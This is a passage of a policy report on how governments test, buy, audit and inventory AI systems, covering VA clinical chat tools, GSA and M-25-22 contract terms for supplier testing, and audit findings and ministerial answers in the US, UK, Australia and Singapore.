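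The inspectors didn't report that any patient had been harmed, but they cited Asgari and colleagues' study of AI-written clinical notes, which found a hallucination rate of 1.5%. Of those hallucinations, 44% were major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. If the 1.5% is a rate per sentence and errors occur independently, about one in eight 20-sentence notes would contain a major hallucination before anybody checked it. The VA's rate could be higher or lower because it depends on the model and the instructions. The department had not evaluated the shared instructions or their results.

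VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for checking the output. One cited guidance to push risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level". White House policy did tell agencies to remove needless bureaucracy, but it also requires safeguards in proportion to the risk. The VA already applied such safeguards, including testing before launch and continued monitoring, to a separate tool that listens to appointments and drafts notes. It had classed that tool as high-impact AI, the federal category for systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. The inspectors found that most of the shared clinical instructions did a similar job to the note-drafting tool, so it is hard to see why the chat tools needed so much less testing and monitoring.

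Neither tool could search the web during the review, but the health service later reported that it had turned on web search in Copilot Chat. That could make answers more current, but it also lets in sources that nobody at the department has chosen. The inspectors don't mention any comparison of clinical answers before and after the change.

The health service accepted two of the three recommendations in full and the third in principle. It plans to add an AI category to the reporting system, train staff to recognise AI-related errors, and issue guidance on clinical use and quality checks. The target date for all three is April 2027, about 15 months after the first warning. The inspectors also used Copilot Chat for their own review, using instructions they had tested and checking the output against the original documents.

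### Acting on the results

After finding disparities by age and nationality, the DWP promised to retrain the advances model but kept it running in the meantime. Amsterdam stopped using Smart Check after its pilot.

Amsterdam's decision was easier in some ways because the city did not yet depend on its model, whereas the DWP had relied on its own for years. This is a good reason to agree on the limits before launch. In its public record, the DWP doesn't say how large a fall in performance would lead to retraining, or what result would make it switch the model off.

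## Testing AI bought from suppliers

Amsterdam and the DWP could retrain their models because they controlled them. A department that rents a chatbot or buys face-matching software can run only the tests that the product and contract allow.

### What each level of access allows

An outside tester with full access, sometimes called "white box" access, can see the inner workings of the system. At the other extreme, a tester may get only the relevant documents, as DSIT describes in its 2025 roadmap for third-party assurance. Access to the product's outputs, which is what most customers have, falls between the two.

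A department can learn from a supplier's documents what was tested and how, but not whether the results would hold for its own cases. Suppose a supplier reports that its fraud model catches 95% of frauds, wrongly flags 5% of honest cases, and that 95% of the cases it flags are fraudulent. All three figures can be true if half the supplier's test cases were fraudulent. Among 10,000 requests of which 200 are fraudulent, the model would, at the same rates, flag 190 fraudulent requests and 490 honest ones, so only 28% of its flags would be right. The department could work this out from the documents, but it would have to test the model on its own cases to find out whether the 95% and 5% rates still apply. The US rules on politically neutral language models, M-26-04, nevertheless rely mostly on documents.

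A department with access to a tool's outputs can run most of the tests described so far. Swapping "Mr" for "Mrs" in care notes requires only the two summaries, and the National Physical Laboratory's test of police face searches required photographs and match scores. The tester can see what would happen at other thresholds only if the product returns a score for each case, rather than just "match" or "no match". The tester also needs a way to send thousands of cases automatically, because typing them into a web page would take weeks.

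| | Documents only rule out | Outputs only rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Bias checks | Measuring referral or error rates on the department's own cases | Checking the training data for gaps, or reweighting it |
| Red teaming | Any attack on the product | Reading its hidden instructions, or switching off one safeguard to test the others |
| Monitoring | Any independent check for drift | Comparing live inputs with the training data, or confirming which version is running |

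A product's outputs can show that it treats two groups differently, but not why. A tester can vary one input at a time to see which ones change the score, but correcting the model the way Amsterdam did requires the training data.

A government with access to a model and its data could in principle run any of these tests. It would still need people who can use that access, and nobody could read all the text used to train a large language model. Access also would not solve the DWP's problem with ethnicity, because the DWP was missing information about the claimants.

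### The US study of AI purchases

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, published in April 2026, is the fullest account of how departments handle buying AI. The auditors examined 13 purchases in depth: four each at the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs (VA) and two at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole federal government. They read 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed officials at the Department of Commerce, which includes NIST.

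Officials at all five agencies reported difficulties in six areas:

- finding subject experts
- protecting government data and securing intellectual property rights
- slow purchasing procedures and unsuitable types of contract
- defining requirements and contract terms
- testing early and evaluating continuously
- understanding prices and total cost

GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety and built the list from the complaints it heard most often, so the study shows which problems can occur but not how common they are.

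The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a generative AI tool to help communities write plans for reducing disaster damage, but it could not require the supplier to test the tool after the award. FEMA had used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long, and this limited the AI terms it could add.

FEMA also bought software that assesses damage to buildings from aerial images. Staff noticed that it had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected more errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier but did not document the problem, so colleagues elsewhere using the same contract might have had to rediscover it. FEMA also had not secured certain data rights, so it could not share the software's outputs with federal and state partners. Homeland Security told the auditors in February 2026 that FEMA had retired both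 tools.

Maven, a military programme that looks for possible targets in images, began without well-defined requirements because the Defense Department wanted the technology quickly. Officials then found they could not hold suppliers to account for weekly deliverables. They have since added performance measures and given several suppliers small contracts so that officials can test the products before buying more. GSA repeatedly tests the models offered through USAi, its chatbot platform for federal agencies, partly to find out whether new versions justify their often much higher prices.

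An agency's right to test a supplier's AI is of little use unless someone can design the test. VA officials buying software to help assess benefit claims struggled even to set criteria for choosing a supplier, because they had too little technical expertise. NIST officials said that no well-defined, universal tests for AI exist yet, so an agency cannot buy a standard one.

The VA had also dropped SoKat, a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, because it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify the extra cost. Nobody wrote down the lessons, though they could have been useful as the VA was buying other AI for suicide prevention. GAO recommended that the four agencies whose purchases it examined collect such lessons systematically and share them, and all four agreed. This should help future buyers, but contracts without testing clauses will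 still lack them.

### What M-25-22 asks for

All 44 contracts predate the current federal purchasing rules, which the White House budget director set out in memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). The rules apply to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to renewals after that date. National security systems are exempt.

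Before choosing a supplier, an agency must test the proposed products "to the greatest extent practicable". The contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. For independent evaluations, the agency must use test data it defined itself. The data should resemble live cases as closely as possible, and the supplier should not be able to see it. The supplier must provide the access and time the agency needs.

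A supplier that had seen the test questions for its chatbot could raise the chatbot's score without improving its answers to new questions. Hiding the questions is difficult when the supplier hosts the product, because each question has to pass through the supplier's servers. The memorandum suggests that agencies consider a test environment on their own network, which would keep the questions from the supplier if the product can run there. For other products, the agency can withhold the correct answers and replace some of the questions for each test. Contracts must also bar suppliers from training commercial models on the agency's non-public inputs without the agency's consent.

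For high-impact AI, the contract must secure the minimum safeguards in a companion memorandum, M-25-21. Agencies are only "encouraged" to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the supplier return to the old version if the new one fails. They may also let the supplier do the testing, provided that they watch closely and get results detailed enough to verify or reproduce, where practicable.

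The memorandum doesn't cover common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that corrects grammar. Negotiating the right to test a feature like that would waste time. But suppliers can add AI features after purchase, and agencies only have to consider asking for notice of them. GSA acquired a chatbot it had never specified when the supplier of its building maintenance software offered one as an extra.

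### Contract terms that make testing possible

GSA has since turned some of this into standard contract wording. Its clause on language models took effect on 19 October 2026, though contracting officers could use it earlier (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). GSA also planned to add the clause to its main catalogue of pre-approved suppliers in a November update.

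| Term | M-25-22 | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|
| Test access | Required | Agency may run automated tests on the live system |
| Notice of model changes | Agencies should consider asking for notice of new features | Seven days after the supplier identifies a harmful change, and a period of overlap with a new model |
| Incident reports | No specific duty | 72 hours for a material violation of the clause |
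| Data for group comparisons | Agency's own test data, with no mention of group records | None reported |
| Right to publish | Protects disclosure inside government only | None reported |

**Test access.** The GSA's AI contract clause lets the government run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses. Zava (2026) explains in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the agency can test the product as configured for its own users, and that the supplier must make its best efforts to provide the tools. Testing that version is better than seeing a demonstration on a separate copy, which may have different filters. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. That could matter to a red team, since a supplier's ordinary terms may forbid attacks. But a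 right to run automated tests may not cover a person attacking the product by hand, so an agency that wants manual testing should ask for it explicitly.

For agents, the supplier must provide a summary of the actions, retrieved sources and model choices that the system records. According to the clause, this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", but a tester could still use it to see which tool an agent used to send data out.

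The supplier's seven-day reporting period begins when it identifies a change that materially weakens safeguards, increases bias or makes answers worse. A supplier that doesn't look for such changes may never have to report one, so the agency still needs to run its own test questions regularly.

When a supplier replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new versions side by side for at least 30 days if the new version is major, or 15 days if it is minor. In the monitoring example, a team needed about 700 graded answers from each version to have a good chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%. Grading 700 answers within 15 calendar days means grading 65 to 70 every working day. A team can manage this if it has its questions, marking guide and graders ready, and it needs fewer answers if it puts the same questions to both versions. For a fraud model,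 15 days would rarely be long enough to learn which flags were right.

The promise is weaker if the contractor is reselling another company's model. It must then pass on the developer's retirement notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide early access to the replacement. Zava gives a current example. On 30 September, Anthropic announced that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. A customer buying through a contractor might have had 54 days' notice instead of 61. OpenAI had also scheduled its Evals testing service to close on 30 November, so some customers could have lost a model and their means of testing its replacement on the same day.

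If a supplier only has to report violations of the contract clause, it may not have to report errors made by the AI. For example, a summariser may invent a diagnosis without the supplier having broken any term. A duty to report serious errors, including those found by other customers, would be more useful because a fault in a shared model probably affects all of them.

**Data for group comparisons.** If a supplier reports that its software flagged 5% of applicants, it may have flagged 12% of a group that makes up one eighth of applicants and 4% of everyone else. To check for such differences, the department needs the software's output for each case, with a reference number so that it can add age or nationality from its own records. It also needs the outcome of each case to compare how often the software is wrong about each group, not just how often it flags them.

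**The right to publish.** M-25-22 forbids contract terms that stop agencies from sharing test methods and results internally. This does not help a city or a foreign government considering the same product. Test results can be published, as the National Physical Laboratory has done with bias results for two suppliers' face-search algorithms.

GSA's new clause has a larger gap than any of these. It applies only where a language model is a material feature of the product and handles government data, so it leaves out ordinary fraud-scoring models and face matchers. Error rates by group are easiest to define for those systems, and a wrong flag from one can stop a payment or make somebody a suspect.

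The clause lets the government suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft tied suspension to unresolved performance problems. The clause is still too new to show how suppliers will behave when an agency invokes it. GSA's repeated tests for USAi and Maven's small trial contracts, which both predate the clause, are better evidence of how terms work in practice.

### Hiring an outside assurer

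A department without its own experts can hire a firm to do the testing, but it may struggle to tell a good firm from a bad one. DSIT counted 524 companies in the UK assurance market in 2024 and acknowledged that the quality of their services was unclear. Certificates for assurance skills existed, but none came from an organisation accredited by the UK Accreditation Service. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report which found that 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. Firms that rely on such tools could give poor advice.

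DSIT considered certifying the assurance process, accrediting firms, and setting professional standards for individuals, and preferred the last for now. It objected to certifying the process because best practice is still developing, so a certificate could imply agreement that does not exist. Certification can also be slow. One established cybersecurity scheme takes six months to a year on average, and an AI supplier may replace its model several times in that period.

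A professional qualification would help a department choose a competent tester, but it would not give the tester access to the information needed for the job. Assurers told the government that they often cannot get this information, and DSIT planned to have a consortium work out what information different kinds of assurance require. That could be the most useful part of the roadmap for buyers, because a department could copy the consortium's list into a contract.

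The consortium started work in June 2026 for an initial term of one year. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, its tasks are to draw up a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and the list of information that assurers need. Progress so far is mostly organisational. The trade association techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) noted at the launch that the field still had no agreed skills framework or professional body. DSIT also promised £11 million for new assurance methods, with a first round of applications due in spring 2026, but that money is for the risks of highly capable AI and may do little for a council buying a tool to rank housing applications.

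### A security standard and a late framework

UK buyers can write ETSI EN 304 223 into a contract. This is the technical security standard that a UK minister cited when asked about red teaming. ETSI, a European standards body, based it on a voluntary code of practice that the UK government published in January 2025. The code's 13 principles range from design to the secure disposal of data and models.

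Several of the code's provisions would help a buyer. The code expects developers to test a system's security before release and share the findings with the organisation that will operate it. The operator should then do its own testing with the developer's support, and both should use independent security testers. Developers should also help operators evaluate model changes, for instance by giving them early access to a new version, which is similar to the overlap in GSA's clause.

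The standard is about security, so a supplier could meet all of it and still sell a fraud model that wrongly flags older claimants three times as often as younger ones. Suppliers don't have to follow the standard unless a law or contract requires them to.

The government had promised Parliament's Public Accounts Committee a framework for buying AI by January 2026. In May, DSIT's most senior official moved the date to September, according to a summary of the committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). The letter reported that departments could now reach 598 suppliers through the government's AI purchasing system, about 85% of them small or medium-sized firms. This gives departments more choice but also more products to test, often from companies with few staff to help.

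### Singapore's answer on security software

In April 2026 Andre Low, a Singaporean MP, asked about the security agencies' use of predictive analytics and data-fusion software, which combines records from many sources. He asked whether the agencies commissioned independent audits of suppliers' algorithms, and whether the government was satisfied that it could verify the methods before relying on them.

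In its reply, *Independent audits and verification of algorithms used in third-party predictive analytics* (2026), the Ministry of Home Affairs said it evaluates all such software, including the underlying algorithms, under its own AI governance framework. It added that independent assessments and audits take place before and after deployment "to ensure compliance".

Auditing both before and after launch is more than many departments promise. But the ministry did not name an auditor, describe a test or give a result, and its answer leaves Low's second question largely open. An auditor could confirm that an agency had followed the framework by reading its risk assessments, without seeing how the supplier's software ranks people. Secrecy about the security agencies' targets is understandable, but the ministry could have disclosed how much access its auditors get without helping anyone evade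 the software.

### Why suppliers limit access

Suppliers worry first about exposing trade secrets. A company may have spent years collecting its training data, and an assurer who sees it might soon work for a competitor. GSA partly accepted this argument in its June draft, which exempted trade secrets from some documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

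Suppliers' argument for secrecy is strong for training data and model weights, but much weaker for outputs, which the customer sees anyway. A department can calculate false positive rates for each group without learning how the model works. If an assurer needs to look inside the model, the supplier can let them run tests in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that releases only the results. The AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have piloted this. The approach protects the supplier's secrets but requires its cooperation, and someone still has to check that the model in the enclave is the one the department uses.

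Suppliers also worry about security. Each extra person with access to a model's weights or internal instructions could leak them, and training data may contain personal information. DSIT notes that firms sometimes fear sharing too much because nobody has told them exactly what an assurer needs. A short, agreed list of what to share would help both suppliers and assurers. Refusing all testing on security grounds makes less sense, because attackers can probe the system without the supplier's permission.

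PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, urged GSA to reduce the compliance burden in its draft clause and called some duties unworkable for developers who publish their models' weights. Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. This spares developers who have no contact with the agency, but it may also leave the agency with no direct claim on the people who know most about the model.

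Testing costs are hardest on small suppliers. If an evaluation costs £60,000, it adds 3% to a £2 million contract and 60% to one worth £100,000. Departments could reduce this cost for suppliers by paying for tests themselves, or by sharing them, as GSA does when it tests models for every agency that uses USAi. Each department would then only have to test what it had added, such as documents and instructions, and how the product performs on its own cases.

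## What audits and inventories show departments have not done

A contract can give a department the right to test a system, but it doesn't ensure that anyone runs the tests. White House memorandum M-25-21 required US federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to their high-impact AI by 3 April 2026 or stop using it. The safeguards include testing before launch, impact assessments and monitoring.

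### The April 2026 deadline

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop reporters contacted 28 agencies about their progress. Agencies report on these safeguards in an AI inventory, a published list of the AI systems they use. Some had finished, some had reclassified their tools, and some had published nothing.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
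| Veterans Affairs (VA) | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details |
| NASA | Had one high-impact use, with monitoring protocols unfinished and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use and recorded no appeal process for the other two |
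| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Reclassified one tool as not high-impact, and had not met all the requirements for the one still in use |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Had published no update |

The VA had by far the most compliance work. Staff filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 AI uses, 810 in total. These uses include tools that help clinicians review colonoscopies and breast exams. The VA also pulled back four uses, which suggests that the deadline had some effect, since it could have filled in the fields for those four as well if it had only wanted to complete the form.

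NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails. But according to its own inventory, the agency was still developing the monitoring protocols and had not finished the independent review.

The Energy Department's two uses were Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Once the department reclassified them, the safeguards no longer applied. The reclassification may well be correct, because an assistant that drafts emails for physicists is rarely the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. But VA clinicians use a version of Copilot to write notes for patients' records, so the risk depends on how staff use the product. Copilot Studio is harder to classify, because staff can use it to build new agents after the department has classified it.

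The Department of Energy also issued one of the few waivers. An agency can waive a safeguard that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operation". The department's chief AI officer waived the independent review of a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The department doesn't class this tool as high-impact, so the memorandum did not require the review.

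Waivers may become more common. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) directive now lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on particular uses. The White House rules would presumably still apply, but they also allow waivers.

DHS posted its inventory update months after the deadline, according to FedScoop. By April, a partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days, though agencies had a year's notice of the deadline. It is unclear whether NASA, State and the EPA have since completed the missing items, or whether the other four late departments have published updates.

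Of those four, the Justice Department matters most because it includes the FBI. The FBI had nine high-impact uses, including face recognition, and had not completed the required impact assessments on issues such as bias, safety and performance, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. Other Justice Department agencies had not completed theirs either.

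### What an inventory entry can prove

An inventory entry is an agency's statement about its own system. Thorough testing may lie behind it, but a reader sees only the statement.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, uses an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from their faces, fingerprints and identity documents. For its inventory entry, ICE had to state whether it monitors the app for harm to privacy and civil rights. It answered, "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). ICE gave no monitoring results or error rate.

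ICE also said it does not own, train, test or evaluate the models that do the matching, because another DHS agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), operates them. CBP may have tested them well. But in the UK test of police face searches, one setting produced false matches in about one in a thousand searches for White women and one in ten for Black women, and a department could have described either rate as "sufficient".

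In February, GAO found that DHS's January inventory contained the required information, but GAO did not examine whether the systems were accurate. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal standards of transparency. Both can be true if an agency can pass GAO's check by writing something in every field, while the critics wanted enough detail to judge a particular tool's risks.

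Australian agencies' transparency statements have a similar weakness, because a department can publish a complete statement before it has finished listing its AI uses. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*, a web page that relies on a language model to read these statements, gives the department eight out of eight for including what the national standard requires. As of September 2026, however, the department's register of AI uses was still only planned. According to the tracker, in July the department also removed a section that had promised approved performance measures for every use.

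An auditor could learn much more with modest effort by picking 20 of the VA's 90 uses at random and asking for the test report on each. If all 20 reports exist, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than 11 of the 90 uses lack one. If five are missing, roughly a quarter of all the uses probably lack one. The auditor would then have to read the reports, because an agency can truthfully say it tested a tool whether it used 30 cases or 30,000.

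### What auditors found

The Defense Department is exempt from some of the inventory requirements, as GAO noted in its work on generative AI, so outsiders depend more on auditors. GAO published an audit of the department's approach to responsible AI on 14 October 2026. Officials told the auditors that the department had 378 AI uses as of February. The auditors looked at uses such as automatic target recognition and AI agents in selected parts of the department, but they assessed guidance, implementation and oversight, not the accuracy of particular systems.

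The US Department of Defense adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, added six priority areas in 2021, and drew up 64 lines of effort in 2022 to put them into practice. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office writes the department's AI policy, and the armed services and defence agencies carry it out.

GAO found problems with collaboration and staffing. It recommended that the office define roles, responsibilities and a meeting schedule for the forum where parts of the department resolve problems with responsible AI. This implies that the forum still lacked some of these four years after the department assigned its 64 tasks. GAO also told the office to address its workforce needs, and suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on similar issues.

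The department has meanwhile made speed a priority, and its January 2026 strategy sets new timelines for AI development. The office's responsible AI division was assigned both to build trust through testing and monitoring and to remove policy and regulatory barriers. Those aims conflict when the barrier is itself a test that takes three months. Since August 2025 the office has also reported to the head of research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary. That may bring testers closer to the engineers, but it gives them less direct access to the department's top leaders if they want to stop a project.

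In February 2025, the Australian National Audit Office published an audit of the Australian Taxation Office's governance of AI. It found that the tax office had 43 AI models in use in May 2024 and had not completed data ethics assessments for 74% of them, or about 32. The auditors judged the tax office's AI governance arrangements only partly effective. The models without assessments may still be fair and accurate, but the tax office had less evidence that they were.

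The best UK figures are older and come from a National Audit Office survey of government bodies in autumn 2023, which received 87 replies. Only 30% of respondents, about 26 bodies, had risk and quality assurance processes that explicitly covered AI, according to the National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). Another 46% planned to introduce them. Of the 32 bodies that had already deployed AI, only 15 said they always or usually identified AI uses at an organisational level before deployment. In the others, a team could have launched a tool before anyone responsible for assurance knew about it.

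Those answers are now three years old, and the government has since published its AI Playbook and testing framework. But in its 2026 guide, the NAO still describes departments' maturity as variable and warns of pilots drifting into live use without proper controls. This is a particular problem for testers because, without a launch decision, nobody has to ask for the test report.

### What ministers say

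In July 2026 an MP asked the Ministry of Justice what standards it had set to measure the safe and ethical use of AI legal assistants during their trial, which had not yet begun. The ministry replied that it requires any AI tool to be tested for accuracy, bias, fairness and reliability before deployment, that monitoring continues afterwards, and that a suitably qualified person reviews the outputs, according to UK Parliament's *Administration of Justice* (2026).

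This requirement is a firmer commitment than many departments have made. But the ministry did not report how many of its tools had passed the tests. It also did not name a standard, although the MP had asked for one.

Two months later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) mentioned evidence about AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. The ministry, which is responsible for prisons in England and Wales, would answer this concern better by publishing any bias results it has for such tools than by restating the requirement.

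In March 2026, Baroness Lloyd was asked how the UK government had assessed the safety and reliability of AI in public services. Her reply the next month, according to UK Parliament's records, listed guidance but cited no assessment of how well the systems work. She said departments are "expected to" consider risks throughout a system's life, and that the cross-government framework supports proportionate testing and monitoring.

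In February, the minister Ian Murray told an MP that all the government's AI projects are safeguarded by access to its guidance, tools and expertise on responsible AI. Access to guidance is useful, but a team may never read it. In the same reply, published in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), Murray said that there was no single mandated way of counting the AI tools in use across government. Without a count, the government cannot calculate what share of them anybody has tested.

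Murray also explained how the government enforces its transparency standard, under which departments publish records of their algorithmic tools. Before a team receives money for a tool within the standard's scope, it must commit to publishing a record. This gives the Treasury and the centre of government some leverage at the start of a project. They have less leverage over a tool that needs no new budget, such as an AI feature that a supplier adds to a department's existing software, or over a team that commits to publishing a record and then forgets.

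The DWP gave a similarly general answer on 2 November 2026. Ben Spencer, the MP who had asked about its fraud models, asked what discussions it had held with three government digital and security bodies about buying AI. According to UK Parliament, the DWP replied that it follows the government's purchasing guidelines and that suppliers must provide "relevant AI and security evidence", which it assesses against security requirements. The DWP did not mention any discussions. A check against security requirements would be unlikely to reveal that a product makes more mistakes about older claimants.

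Departments that gave these answers may have done good work, poor work or none, and more guidance would help in only some of those cases. A tool may fall outside the rules, or the rules may require a test without giving a method. A department may know the method but lack the people or data to use it, or it may have run the test and not published the results.

### Tools that fall outside the rules

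The US safeguards apply only to high-impact AI, and each agency decides which of its tools qualify. In January 2026 the Small Business Administration (SBA) signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir for a fraud prevention pilot. The agency's inspector general thought a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans was high-impact. Managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026). The SBA had also left the pilot out of its inventory.

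The inspector general found that the SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses, so its managers had reached their conclusion without an agreed method. The agency has accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, but its record is not encouraging. According to Hansen, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, the SBA published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, partly because officials believed they had no AI to report, although they had at least one AI system.

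Agencies often argue that a tool is not high-impact because a person reviews its output. DHS uses a tool called ELITE to extract addresses from records such as warrants. The department presumed that ELITE was high-impact and then determined that it was not. It says officers review the leads before they act. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this kind of defence a fallacy. The government's personnel office has likewise advised that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants for federal jobs probably falls outside the high-impact category, as Alder (2026) reports in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*.

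Human review is a better reason to exempt some tools than others. An officer who opens the warrant and reads the address has checked ELITE's output against the original, but an officer who only checks that the extracted address looks plausible will miss most errors. A recruiter who reads the 50 applications that a tool ranked highest can correct mistakes among those 50, but will never notice the good candidate in 51st place. An agency that wants an exemption because people review a tool's output should therefore have to show what those reviewers see and how many errors they catch.

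Even for high-impact tools, the rules on bias have become less specific. The Biden administration's 2024 memorandum explicitly required agencies to assess whether a system performs worse for some demographic groups. The 2025 memorandum still requires impact assessments that include data on protected groups but does not repeat the instruction to check for worse performance, EconoTimes notes. An agency might reasonably conclude that it can comply without comparing error rates between groups.

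In the UK, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law on AI "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinates its regulation. It wants a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. UK Parliament records show that when an MP raised the testing of AI in November 2025, the minister Kanishka Narayan replied that data protection, equality and other laws already regulate AI. Both have a point, because equality law can apply to a department whose fraud model discriminates unlawfully, but it doesn't tell the department which error rates to calculate before launch.

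### Rules without a method

Ministers seldom say outright that they have no technical guidance on a subject, and more often cite something that serves another purpose. When answering, Narayan cited a government competition that had supported new ways to address bias and helped two regulators shape their own guidance, but did not name a standard bias check. In June 2026 Murray was asked how the Data and AI Ethics Framework would ensure the accuracy of AI-drafted advice to ministers. He said it covers fairness, accountability and similar themes but "does not replace technical or regulatory guidance", according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministers* (2026). Asked about red teaming the same month, he cited a security standard but no requirement to attack AI tools before buying them.

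In Northern Ireland, a civil service policy from June 2024 requires the senior official responsible for information risk to approve every use of AI in the Executive Office, the department that supports the First Minister and deputy First Minister. A data protection officer, an IT security officer and a senior official from the team making the request support that decision, according to *AQW 48759/22-27* (McGlone, 2026). These people can judge whether a tool handles personal data lawfully and securely, but none of their roles necessarily involves evaluating a model. The person approving a summariser might therefore never learn how often it leaves out something important.

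The region's draft strategy will not fill the gap. The Executive Office's *Northern Ireland’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Consultation Report 2026* (2026) describes the strategy as "not a technical manual" and invites public bodies to adopt the tools and approaches that suit them. That is normal for a strategy, but the technical guidance then has to come from elsewhere.

Without a method, people can follow the same rule and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose three analysts must test the fraud model from the worked example in the benefit fraud section, and their only instruction is to check it for bias. One compares referral rates and reports a ratio of 1.24, just inside the four-fifths rule. Another compares precision and reports a ratio of 1.61, well outside it. The third compares false positive rates and finds no difference. All three have followed the instruction, so a manager who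 wants to launch the model can choose a report that supports doing so.

The UK's cross-government testing framework has narrowed this gap by describing tests for each type of system, though it sets no pass mark and departments need not follow it. Before it existed, some bodies told the National Audit Office that they found the range of guidance hard to navigate and did not know where to find a definitive view. The new documents may have eased that problem in some ways and added to it in others. Baroness Lloyd referred to six sources of guidance or standards in her answer alone, and a small agency has to work out which of them applies to a chatbot.

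### Methods without staff or data

Departments need skilled staff to test and monitor their AI tools, and many struggle to find them. In the 2023 survey, 70% of UK bodies said difficulty recruiting or keeping people with AI skills was a barrier to using AI. The VA has told GAO that it is short of technical resources and money, has trouble hiring AI staff, and finds it difficult to comply with federal AI policy. These problems are a reason to look closely at the department's 810 completed fields, although managers may have found the staff to meet the deadline. GAO's study of AI purchases found a similar shortage of experts.

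The Defense Department has not yet finished identifying its AI staff. GAO recommended that it set a timeline for defining and identifying this workforce, and the department partly agreed. In August 2024 it planned to code the relevant jobs in its personnel records by September 2026, but said it needed more money to do everything GAO asked. As of September 2025 it had given GAO no further information. It expected to finish responding to one of the recommendations by the end of March 2027. Until the coding is complete, it will be hard for the department to know whether it has enough testers for 378 AI uses.

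Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that Rojas would instead give AI agents minimal privileges, isolate parts of the network and monitor the tools continuously. A Customs and Border Protection official at the same event favoured keeping humans involved.

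Limited privileges are a good safeguard, but network monitoring mainly detects security problems. It would probably not reveal that an agent had misread a farmer's application and recommended the wrong payment, because the traffic would look normal.

The department may also not know about every tool it has to monitor. Its watchdog found that it lacked reliable inventory tracking and formal risk reviews before deployment, according to *USDA AI Oversight and Cybersecurity Gaps* (2026), a digest of press coverage. The digest is weak evidence, but if it is right, continuous monitoring would cover only the tools the department has listed.

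Missing data can also prevent a well-staffed team from measuring bias. The DWP lacked claimants' answers about their ethnicity, so more guidance on calculating ratios would not have helped it to measure bias between ethnic groups.

### Tests nobody has published

Outsiders cannot tell whether an unpublished test was ever done. ICE's monitoring of Mobile Fortify may be excellent, but the agency has published no evidence of it.

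According to EconoTimes, an earlier audit by the DHS inspector general found that the department had excluded 66 AI uses on its internal inventory from public reporting without formal justification. Many of the exclusions may have had good reasons, since a list of surveillance tools could help smugglers, but officials had not written the reasons down, so nobody could check them.

The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) advises each department to record its AI risks in a single log and pass this to a team at the centre of government. If departments send their logs, the team could spot a fault that appears in more than one department. Claimants, councils and MPs cannot see the logs, so the arrangement doesn't help them.

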